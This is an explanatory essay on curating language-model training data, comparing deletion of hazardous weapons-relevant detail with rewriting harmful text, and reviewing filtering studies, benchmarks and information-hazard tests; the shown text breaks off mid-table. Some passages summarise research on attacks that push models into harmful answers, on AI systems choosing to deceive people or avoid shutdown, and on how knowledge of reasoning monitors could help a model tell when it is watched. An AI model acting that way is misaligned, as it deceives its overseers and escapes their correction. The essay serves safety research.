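# Deleting hazardous detail and rewriting the harmful text around it in language-model training data

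## Background: two ways of treating harmful training text, and why to combine them

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a developer first trains a language model, before any training to act as an assistant. Most of it comes from the web, and the rest includes books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers collect the text as documents, such as web pages or papers, and split it into tokens for training. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one. During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens, and the training software adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. Anything that appears often enough in the corpus affects those probabilities, so the model can pick up contempt for foreigners in the same way it picks up French spelling.

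Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. Beam, an open-weight model, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *JT-Safe*, give a range of 15 to 40 trillion for leading models. Research experiments use less text, but still far more than a person could read. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, worked with 500 billion tokens in about 500 million documents. Reading one of those documents every minute, day and night, would take roughly 950 years.

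A small part of the harmful text in training data, the hazardous core, contains facts or steps that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The surrounding text contains attitudes, stories or general discussion about the same subjects, and may be hateful or frightening, but does not give that kind of help. A developer can delete harmful text or rewrite it. A hybrid pipeline does both, and the difficulty is deciding which text to delete and which to rewrite.

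### How a classifier sorts text

Classifiers do the sorting. They are usually small models that give each document a score, and any document at or above a set threshold gets flagged. Minder and colleagues, for instance, scored their whole corpus with a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which grades text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Their threshold of 3 flagged 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the corpus. The threshold is a judgment call, and setting it at 2 would have flagged more text.

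Recall and precision measure how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Suppose a curator has 1,000 documents, 20 of them hazardous, and the classifier flags 25, of which 15 are hazardous. Recall, the share of hazardous text that the classifier flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision, the share of flagged text that is hazardous, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.67.

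Now the curator lowers the threshold. The classifier flags 60 documents and catches 19 of the 20 hazardous ones. Recall rises to 95%, precision drops to 32%, and F1 falls to 0.48. By F1 the second setting is worse, yet a curator worried about weapons might well choose it, since it catches four more hazardous documents for the loss of 31 more harmless ones out of 980. F1 gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and in this field they seldom deserve it. (Plain accuracy misleads even more. A classifier that flags nothing at all is right about 98% of these documents.)

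Maini and colleagues favoured recall. They ran two classifiers over each document and kept the higher score, accepting that some harmless text would score too high. Such errors can be absurd, as when a candidate model that they tried but did not use gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, on the grounds of self-harm and radiation exposure.

### Deletion and recontextualization

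Deletion means removing text so that the model never trains to predict it. For example, a developer who wants a model that cannot give away a famous card trick would remove every page that explains the method. The model would still learn from reviews and biographies that the trick exists and that audiences love it. Anthropic has already used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

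Recontextualization means rewriting harmful text so that it keeps its information but explains, frames or condemns what it describes. For example, if a magician gloats in a forum post about using a trick to humiliate a volunteer, a language model can recount the same events without the gloating and explain why the volunteer felt mocked and what performers owe the people they bring on stage. Maini and colleagues produced over 100 billion tokens of web text rewritten in a similar way. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, using a model to find and rewrite only the toxic spans in a text, with the aim of preserving its meaning.

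Each method has a weakness that follows from how it works. Deletion removes context and useful discussion along with the harm. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier data-cleaning work which found that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise benign documents, so deleting the whole document also removes good text. The losses are also uneven. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of harm filters for pretraining data, every rule-based and classifier-based strategy removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, human annotators marked 76 sentences as practical how-to information that should stay, some of it about health. An annotator objected to another removal as a "loss of some political points of view", while the filters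 let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

Rewriting has the opposite problem, because a rewrite that preserves facts also preserves dangerous ones. If the gloating magician explained how the trick works, a faithful rewrite explains it too, in a kinder tone. Rewriting is meant to preserve facts, and there is evidence that it does. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove the abuse from 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive forum, then fine-tuned a small model on the rewritten text. The tuned model correctly answered 92% of the questions on a quiz about facts from the original posts, a better score than before the tuning. This figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method preserves facts, since the rewriting model also chose the facts for the quiz, which therefore left out any it had overlooked. Even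 so, a change of tone is not a reliable way to obscure technical content.

### One document, three outcomes

A hybrid pipeline keeps, recontextualizes or deletes each piece of text, and it can do all three within a single document. For example, an extremist essay of about 6,000 tokens might open with two paragraphs copied from an encyclopedia entry on an old land dispute. Several pages of grievance, a list of enemies and a call to violence follow, and the essay ends with a hazardous technical appendix.

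The first check uses little compute and might be a search for terms that rarely occur outside the hazardous field. The appendix contains several, so the pipeline passes the essay to a classifier that uses more compute and gives every passage one score for hazardous detail and another for harmful attitude. The encyclopedia paragraphs score low on both, and the pipeline keeps them word for word. The appendix scores above the threshold for hazardous detail, and the pipeline deletes it. The pages in between contain no hazardous detail but endorse murder, so the pipeline sends them to a language model, which rewrites them as an account of what the essay argues, which resentments it plays on and what such arguments have led to.

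A pipeline that could only delete text would probably have dropped the whole essay. The finished model would then be slightly less able to answer questions about how extremist writers recruit, which a teacher or content moderator might reasonably ask. Rewriting without deletion would have added condemnation to the appendix but left the steps in it.

The test for hazardous detail has to come before the rewriting, because a rewriter that receives the appendix will preserve the information. The rewriter might even make the information clearer, since language models are good at tidying muddled prose. Missing an appendix that scores just under the threshold is therefore a more serious error in a hybrid pipeline than it first appears.

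Treating text selectively also saves computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting an entire dataset could take, at worst, about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. *Deep Ignorance*, a report by the non-profit research group EleutherAI on deleting biology text from a training corpus, describes a filter that sorted over 400 million documents with less than 1% extra computation. Sorting every document but rewriting only the flagged text around the hazardous detail limits the more computationally intensive step to a small share of the corpus.

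### How researchers measure the result

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from three measurements. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests for hazardous knowledge indirectly. Its multiple-choice questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless expert knowledge close to a dangerous subject that someone would need before making progress on the dangerous part. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making trained models forget, lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%, so if a developer has deleted the right text, the score should fall towards 25%. EleutherAI's best filters brought the biology score close to that level.

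WMDP comes with a companion set of scientific papers. *SHRED* expresses doubt that deleting papers like these removes the answers.

*SHRED* (2026), another paper on forgetting, searched the companion texts for a keyword from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Much of what WMDP tests must therefore come from elsewhere in the corpus, and a filter that recognises only text resembling the companion papers will miss it.

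MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) serves as the control. It has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. If a model's WMDP score falls while its MMLU score holds, the deletion worked as intended, but if both fall, the developer has made a worse model overall. This check only works if the model has general knowledge to lose. The 1.7-billion-parameter models of Maini and colleagues scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU whatever their training data, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their steady scores are almost no evidence of whether the treatment reduced their knowledge.

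Researchers measure how a model responds to harmful requests, which neither test covers, by its attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests, often disguised or reworded to get past the model's training, that the model complies with. The rate depends heavily on how researchers count successes. Minder and colleagues sample five answers to most requests and count a success if any of them is harmful. Under that rule, a model that had an independent 10% chance of complying on each try would score 41%.

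Attack success rates also depend on when they are measured. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, all the models had rates near zero straight after safety training. The model trained on unfiltered web text reached 38.8% only after further training on harmless school mathematics problems. For these reasons, attack success rates are hard to compare across papers, and comparisons within one paper are much more informative. The rate also measures compliance rather than competence, since a model can agree to a dangerous request and then get the science wrong.

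### Whether anyone has tested the combination

No published study appears to have trained a model on text that received all three treatments, with deletion used only for weapons-relevant detail, though several come close.

The closest precedent for combining deletion and rewriting is a single step in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. Training only on text with a safety score of 0 raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the text that scored 1 to 3 lowered it to 33.6%. That version apparently left out text that scored 4 or 5, so it kept some of the corpus, rewrote some and removed the rest. But the scores measure how harmful a text is overall, so a vicious rant with no technical content can score higher than a paper full of technical detail. The evaluations covered behaviour and general ability but not hazardous knowledge. In the next step, the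 researchers also brought back the most harmful text as source material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran a similar experiment on a small scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They kept the clean sentences of a small corpus, had a language model rewrite the toxic ones, and discarded the 0.42% that it could not clean up. Rewriting reduced the trained model's social bias only a little, while deleting all the toxic sentences reduced it considerably but slightly weakened the model's language ability. They suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases into the corpus. The finding gives some reason to doubt that rewriting is the better treatment for attitudes, but it does not refute that view, because the trained model was very small and of an older design, and stereotyping is quite different from compliance with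 harmful requests.

Other work combines the two treatments differently. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained some models on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then added rewritten harmful text and refusals. Under ordinary sampling, these schedules produced the safest models straight after pretraining, and safe text alone throughout produced the least safe. This favours using both methods, but the schedules only delay harmful subjects and don't exclude any permanently. Feng and colleagues, at China Mobile, filtered their data for safety and labelled documents with details such as source, date and safety risk. However, labels don't change a document's wording, and the team made too many other changes at once to attribute the outcome to combining filtering with labels.

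Researchers have tested deletion and rewriting separately, deletion mainly against hazardous knowledge and rewriting mainly against harmful behaviour, so the case for combining them is an inference. It is a reasonable one, though the two methods could interfere with each other. For example, a rewriter might restore a detail that the filter had just removed. No experiment has yet checked a single model for both hazardous knowledge and harmful behaviour. The inference also depends on knowledge and behaviour responding differently to what a corpus leaves out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that they do in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the full paper behind EleutherAI's report, but present this as speculation.

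## Knowledge and propensity: the distinction that justifies two treatments

Knowledge here means precise facts or procedures that a model can state or use, such as how a card trick works. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as sneering at the volunteer during the trick. A model can have either one without the other. The hybrid pipeline also depends on the claim that deleting text works well against knowledge but badly against propensities.

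O'Brien and colleagues proposed that claim to reconcile their results with those of two other studies. They had deleted biology text from a training corpus, and the resulting models lacked much of the proxy knowledge and were slow to regain it, even when trained on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Maini and colleagues, however, had trained models without harmful text, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had compared models trained with and without toxic text. In both studies, the models with cleaner training data were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers after safety training. Both teams suspected that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. That explanation does not fit the biology result, so O'Brien and colleagues suggested, in what they call speculation, that it holds for propensities and not for knowledge.

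The argument for treating the two differently has three premises:

1. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, and a model that never trains on them cannot show it.
2. Propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, need no precise knowledge. They arise from text spread throughout the corpus, so deleting documents does not reliably remove them.
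3. A model may need to have met bad behaviour in its training data before it can learn to recognise and avoid it.

The conclusion is that a developer should delete text to limit a model's knowledge and rewrite text to change its propensities. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis concerns only deletion, and the premises are equally compatible with leaving harmful text unchanged. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) published the closest version of the full proposal in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI systems affects the behaviour of models trained on it. They suggest that it may sometimes be best to add examples of good behaviour, recontextualize existing discussion of misbehaviour and filter out selected harmful content, but they did not test that combination.

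### Knowledge and the documents that carry it

The first premise has the best evidence. General reading about locks, however extensive, won't give a model a specific detail like the combination of a particular safe, and EleutherAI's biology result is consistent with this.

The stronger of the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the final phase, so the "small subset" was not very small. The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Their success shows that deleting a wide margin of biology works, but not that a developer could get the same result by deleting only a few dangerous pages.

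Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the filtering experiments in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They concluded that deletion builds durable safeguards when it covers an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets simple propensities or niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Breadth is therefore a rival explanation for the pattern that O'Brien and colleagues noticed. Casper and O'Brien led both the biology experiments and the later review, so the review is more like a refinement of their own view than an independent check. Its conclusion still matters a good deal for a hybrid pipeline, because such a pipeline tries to delete only a narrow range of material.

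Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They think implementation details may determine whether filtering works, and they complain that developers often do not publish how much text they removed.

A model can also relearn knowledge that was deleted from its training data. In *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to make models resist retraining, researchers filtered medical text out of pretraining and then trained the finished models on medical papers. At the largest scale they tried, the filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict medical text as well as a model trained on everything. When they also penalised the model during pretraining for predicting medical text well, it needed 2.09 million tokens, which the researchers still consider small. These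 figures are not directly comparable with EleutherAI's 300 million tokens, because EleutherAI tested whether its models could answer specific questions, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style.

The premise also doesn't cover facts that someone gives the model, so "cannot show it" means only "cannot supply it from memory". O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool.

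More awkwardly, a model could work out a fact that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless facts. The researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of each one's distance and direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement gave much of a clue. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

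GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. Still, the results were unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake. The city task is also much easier than rebuilding a deleted procedure. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and had about 5,000 consistent measurements for each city, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place.

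But both models are several generations old, and the experiment did not let them reason in writing before answering. Current models can, which gives them another way to fill a gap. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training documents to interpret examples in later ones.

This risk is greater for a hybrid pipeline than for one that deletes whole documents, because the hybrid pipeline keeps the surrounding text and any hints in it. A rewriter that carefully preserves facts will preserve those hints too, and a classifier that scores one passage at a time cannot detect that ten harmless passages are hazardous when combined.

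### Deleting text to change behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues ran one direct check on the second premise. They took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from SafeLM, a model family that Maini and colleagues trained. One was trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both were also trained to follow instructions. The researchers tried several kinds of attack on each and had another model grade the answers to 250 harmful requests.

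On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains the model further to make it comply. It was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the attacker puts examples in the prompt. Both models held up fairly well against two other kinds of attack and scored about the same on tests of general ability. Filtering out harmful content protected this model far less than filtering out biology content protected EleutherAI's.

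One pair of small models is weak evidence, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the result to large ones. The grading also mixed knowledge with propensity, which the hypothesis separates. The grader marked answers for correctness and detail as well as willingness, so a model that readily gave useless advice would score lower than one that gave good advice. The comparison also lacked a third model of the same size with biology text removed from its training data. Such a model would have tested both halves of the hypothesis at once.

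The wider contrast between the studies is harder still to interpret, because they differ in so much else.

| Study | Text that the researchers varied | Model size (parameters) | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion | Answers to biology questions, before and after retraining |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful web text of many kinds | 1.7 billion | Compliance with harmful requests |
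| Li and colleagues | Posts from an abusive forum | About 1 billion | Toxicity of generated text |
| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI systems | 6.9 billion | Choice between a good and a bad action |

Size alone probably does not explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues point to another team that reached similar conclusions with models of 500 million parameters or fewer, although that team used a different method, distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating an existing one. The differences in subject matter and measurement are harder to rule out. A model either knows the right answer to a biology question or doesn't, whereas it can comply with an attacker's request to varying degrees, depending on how the attacker asks.

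The fairest available comparison comes from Tice and colleagues, though they did not set out to test the hypothesis. They used EleutherAI's unfiltered model as their baseline and trained their other models at the same size on the same web corpus. Their filter, which was aimed at behaviour, removed documents about AI, including stories about evil machines, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. EleutherAI's biology filter, which was aimed at knowledge, removed a similar share, 8.42%.

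To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues had a language model write 4,174 scenarios, based on published material about AI safety, in which an AI system must choose between an action its developers would want and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, filtering reduced the rate from 40% to 22%.

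Deletion can therefore change a propensity, so the second premise is wrong if read strictly. Adding text changed the propensity far more. Tice and colleagues trained another model on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. That model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the main set and 6% on the second. A model that received both treatments did about as well as the model that received only the added documents.

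A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% is hardly evidence of a misaligned disposition. The added documents also closely followed the scenarios in the main set, but the rate fell by a similar proportion on the second set, which had no matching documents. A more serious limitation is that choosing an option in a written question is very different from acting on it, and these models were too weak for more realistic tests.

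One possible reason filtering worked here but not in the SafeLM models is that discussion of AI is a recognisable topic, which a list of terms can find, while insults and threats turn up in many kinds of text, from court reports to football forums. If so, the success of filtering depends on how concentrated the relevant text is, and the division between knowledge and propensity is only a rough guide to that.

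Image generators show more cleanly what remains after filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, so was 26.4% of the model's output. With no unsafe pictures in training, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe. When the researchers discarded every picture flagged by any of four classifiers (14.7% of the pool), the rate was 13.6%. They suspect that the model composes unsafe scenes from harmless parts. Nine-tenths of the test prompts tried to provoke unsafe images, and with ordinary prompts the rate was about 1% regardless of the training data. The benefit of filtering was also fragile, since fine-tuning the cleanest model on entirely safe photographs raised its rate by 8.7 percentage points. The comparison with text is loose because drawing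 a violent scene is arguably an ability rather than a tendency.

Filtering can also help later in training, though not by much. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) chose which fine-tuning examples to drop by predicting what a dataset would teach a model. On a multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on the filtered data added less misalignment than fine-tuning on the unfiltered data in all four models tried. On a second, more open-ended test of GPT-4.1, the advantage was within the margin of error.

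A weaker version of the second premise still holds. Deleting text can reduce a propensity but usually leaves much of it, and in the one direct comparison, adding good examples reduced it more than deletion did.

### Learning from bad examples

The third premise rests mainly on work by Li and colleagues. They trained models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share rose from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the whole corpus grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, no model did worse merely from having less clean text. They trained two models on each mixture.

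The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automated rater scored the results from 0 to 100 for toxicity. They repeated this after applying several methods of reducing toxicity. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text.

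| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only: ToxiGen / Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% forum text: ToxiGen / Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

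Without treatment, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, as expected. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, although supervised fine-tuning made very little difference. Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of forum text rose to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean-text model's. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed.

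Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network represents a concept as a direction in its internal space, and it has to fit in many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means it shares a line with another concept. In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, the lowest possible average was 0.43, and the common features had values of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled, and its entanglement fell towards the others' level as the researchers added examples of it.

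If toxicity is rare in the corpus, the model's representation of it will overlap heavily with unrelated concepts, and any attempt to suppress it will disturb those too. With more examples, the model forms a more distinct concept of toxicity that later training can target. Results from the larger models gave some support to this account, since simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected toxicity slightly better in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained with none.

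The benefit is smaller than the most striking numbers in the table suggest, because strong steering damaged the forum-trained model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the forum-trained model with strong steering of the clean one, since these settings did similar damage. The forum-trained model still does much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8 (lower is better), but its advantage disappears on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scores 14.3 against 13.3.

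Li and colleagues also tried 200 adversarial prompts on the strongly steered models. The forum-trained model gave harmful answers to 38.5% of them and the clean one to 46%. This difference of 15 prompts could be chance. The evidence for the third premise is therefore reasonably good for toxicity in small models, but much weaker for resistance to attack.

Other experiments point the same way without settling the matter. The models that Sam and colleagues trained on safe text alone came out least safe, but they may have lacked practice in refusing more than they lacked acquaintance with harm. (The researchers describe their safe-only training as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but that filter removed biology and left ordinary abuse in place. It is exactly the confusion that the distinction between knowledge and propensity helps to avoid.)

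Tice and colleagues trained one model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After standard safety training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained without them. They suggest early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. However, when the same kind of documents were added at other points in training, the harm lasted.

The premise doesn't seem to apply to knowledge. Developers can train a model to refuse questions on a subject they have filtered out of its training data. This probably works because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests, the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

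This evidence does not show that rewriting harmful text is better than leaving it alone. The benefit in Li and colleagues' experiment came from raw, abusive forum posts, and a rewrite that turns an insult into a bland summary could remove the examples that the model needs. A rewrite that still describes the insult and explains what is wrong with it might keep them. The SafeLM experiments are encouraging on that point, since rewritten text improved on safe text alone. The documents that Tice and colleagues added are also encouraging, because many of them describe an AI system that considers a harmful action, decides against it and gives its reasons. The filtered model in the same study was trained on almost no accounts of AI systems facing such choices, which may be why it did worse.

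### Abilities that mix the two

Fraud does not fit neatly into either category. It takes a willingness to deceive, skill at sounding trustworthy and sometimes a few specific facts, such as how a particular bank checks a caller's identity. A filter could find and delete the facts. But a model learns the skill from novels, sales copy, begging letters and ordinary conversation, and no small set of documents contains it. Persuasion and manipulation consist almost entirely of skills like this. They are abilities rather than propensities, and can be dangerous, but deletion is likely to fail against them for the reason the second premise gives for propensities.

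Computer security poses a different difficulty because the same precise knowledge is used for both attack and defense. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities this closely tied to beneficial ones.

Facts can also create propensities. *Connecting the Dots* cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that replies in German. The model then replied in German when playing that chatbot, without having trained on any examples of such replies. Tice and colleagues think their results have a similar explanation, in which a model learns from the corpus what AI systems are like and behaves accordingly when told that it is one. A factual sentence about AI systems can therefore affect a propensity even if its tone is neutral.

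Their example of text that developers may still need to filter out is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. This is precise knowledge, but it would not help anyone build a weapon. It becomes dangerous only if the model already has a propensity to misbehave when it thinks nobody will notice.

A curator therefore learns more by asking whether the harm depends on specific details, and whether a filter can find the text that contains them, than by asking whether a passage is about knowledge or propensity. Weapons-relevant procedures usually meet both conditions, which is the best argument for reserving deletion for them. A manual for swindlers meets them only in part. The curator could delete the passages on getting past a particular bank's checks and rewrite the rest as a warning to customers, but a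 model trained on the edited text would probably be about as good at sounding trustworthy as one trained on the original.

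## Where procedural detail ends and discussion begins

Before a pipeline can delete the hazardous core and rewrite the text around it, someone has to write a rule for telling them apart. Officials of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar task towards the end of the Second World War. They wanted to publish a general account of the project without helping anyone to copy it, and the physicist Henry Smyth, who was writing the account, needed to know what to leave out. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, Smyth drew up rules with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head. Smyth could include an item only if it met all three of these conditions:

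1. It was important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could guess it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on producing a bomb, or a group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

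Smyth left out the construction of a bomb. In a recollection published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, he described how Tolman then checked the final draft against the rules, paragraph by paragraph.

The third condition is the most instructive for training data because reviewers can all try to estimate what 15 scientists could find out in a year, even if they may never agree on what "dangerous" means.

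### Four tests for the hazardous core

A labeller can look for the hazardous core with four tests, and a stage illusion makes a harmless example.

To test for specificity, the labeller asks whether a reader could act on the text. A plan that gives the size, angle and position of a hidden mirror in a stage illusion is specific, but a review that only mentions the mirror is not. This is the easiest test to apply, because numbers, named parts and ordered steps are visible on the page, but it flags some harmless text and misses some harmful text. A theatre's accounts are full of precise figures that help nobody build anything, while an experienced illusionist may need only the word "mirror" to work out the rest. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls the illusionist's kind of case an idea hazard, because a general idea is enough to create the risk, and distinguishes it from a data hazard,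 which comes from specific data such as a blueprint. The specificity test picks out data hazards but misses idea hazards.

The specificity of a passage also doesn't show whether it is true, and Bostrom counts only true information as an information hazard. A plan for an illusion that gives the wrong angle looks as specific as one that gives the right angle, and a labeller who has never built the illusion cannot tell which plan is correct.

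The test of contribution is whether a passage removes a real obstacle. If any stagehand could find the right angle in an afternoon, and the hard part is building a frame that the audience can't see, the angle contributes little and the design of the frame contributes a lot. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) recommends a related test for new research, how much the information would help both good and bad actors. Of the four tests, contribution is the closest to what a developer cares about. It is also the hardest to apply, because the labeller has to know what the obstacles are, and the few people who do already hold the knowledge that the developer is trying to contain. A labeller who judges passages one at a time may also miss how small contributions add up.

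Availability is whether the reader could easily get the same information elsewhere. If every library has a book containing the plan, deleting the plan from a corpus gives very little protection. *Deep Ignorance* contains a version of this argument: if a model could find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

Nearly everything in a web corpus is also available elsewhere, so if a curator excuses each copy of the plan because other copies exist, no copy gets deleted. Facts that are public separately may also be more useful once someone has put them together. In 1979 the US government obtained a temporary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had worked from public sources. Bostrom describes a further risk, the attention hazard.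 An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find a good one, so merely pointing to a potent idea helps, even if the idea has been in print for years.

The officials who took over the release of atomic information after the war were cautious about treating prior availability as a reason to release it. A committee under Tolman accepted that information "already substantially known outside project" could be considered for release, but it rejected the broader argument that some information could not be kept secret. Quist notes that under a 1947 government bulletin, reviewers could not release information on certain topics just because it had recently been published in a foreign country.

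Separability is whether the rest of the text makes sense without the hazardous part. A magician's biography still makes sense without an appendix that contains the plan for an illusion, but a lesson that builds the illusion from the first page to the last doesn't make sense without its steps. Separability therefore helps the curator decide how much to delete, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the text is. Even after a clean cut, the remaining text can contain clues, such as the magician's complaints about glare and fingerprints.

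A sensible way to combine the tests is to count a passage as part of the hazardous core when it is both specific and a real contribution. Availability should decide only close cases, and separability should determine how much to delete. This combination still misses idea hazards, but deletion can do little about them because general ideas appear throughout the surrounding text that a hybrid pipeline is meant to keep.

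### Hazard and stance

None of the four tests depends on the writer's stance, that is, whether the writer approves of the harm. A text can have any combination of hazard and stance.

| | Describes or condemns the harm | Endorses the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contains hazardous detail | Delete the detail and keep the rest word for word | Delete the detail and rewrite the rest |
| Contains no hazardous detail | Keep | Rewrite |

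Labellers are most likely to go wrong with text that is neutral in tone but hazardous, or hateful but harmless. A courteous, well-referenced paper in a dual-use science may contain the one procedure that a weapons-maker lacks, while a page of slurs may contain nothing that anyone could use. Someone who sorts by how alarming a text feels will delete the slurs and keep the paper, which is close to the opposite of what a hybrid pipeline needs. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to filter out the neutral but hazardous kind. They took their examples of what to filter from a set of 24,453 documents of scientific writing on biology, which a filter for hatred would have passed.

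Bostrom's list of hazards covers both axes. Data and idea hazards belong to the hazard axis. Template hazards, which include the influence of a bad role model, are closer to stance, and so are evocation hazards, in which a vivid description stirs something that a dry account of the same event would not. A rewrite can reduce both by changing the tone and taking away the admiration. (The remaining type, the signalling hazard, concerns what a message reveals about its sender and has little bearing on training data.)

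Rewriting can itself create attention hazards. If the deletion step removes a detail but the rewritten text still explains at length why that detail was so valuable to the attackers, the reader learns where to look. Bostrom was writing about human readers, and it is uncertain how far this applies to a model in training. But the finished model will have human users and could pass the hint on to them.

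### What existing labels measure

Published labelling schemes are better at identifying a text's stance than at identifying hazardous detail. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scheme for public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The scheme scores each text from 0 to 3 on each of five subjects: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.

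| Score | What the text does |
|---|---|
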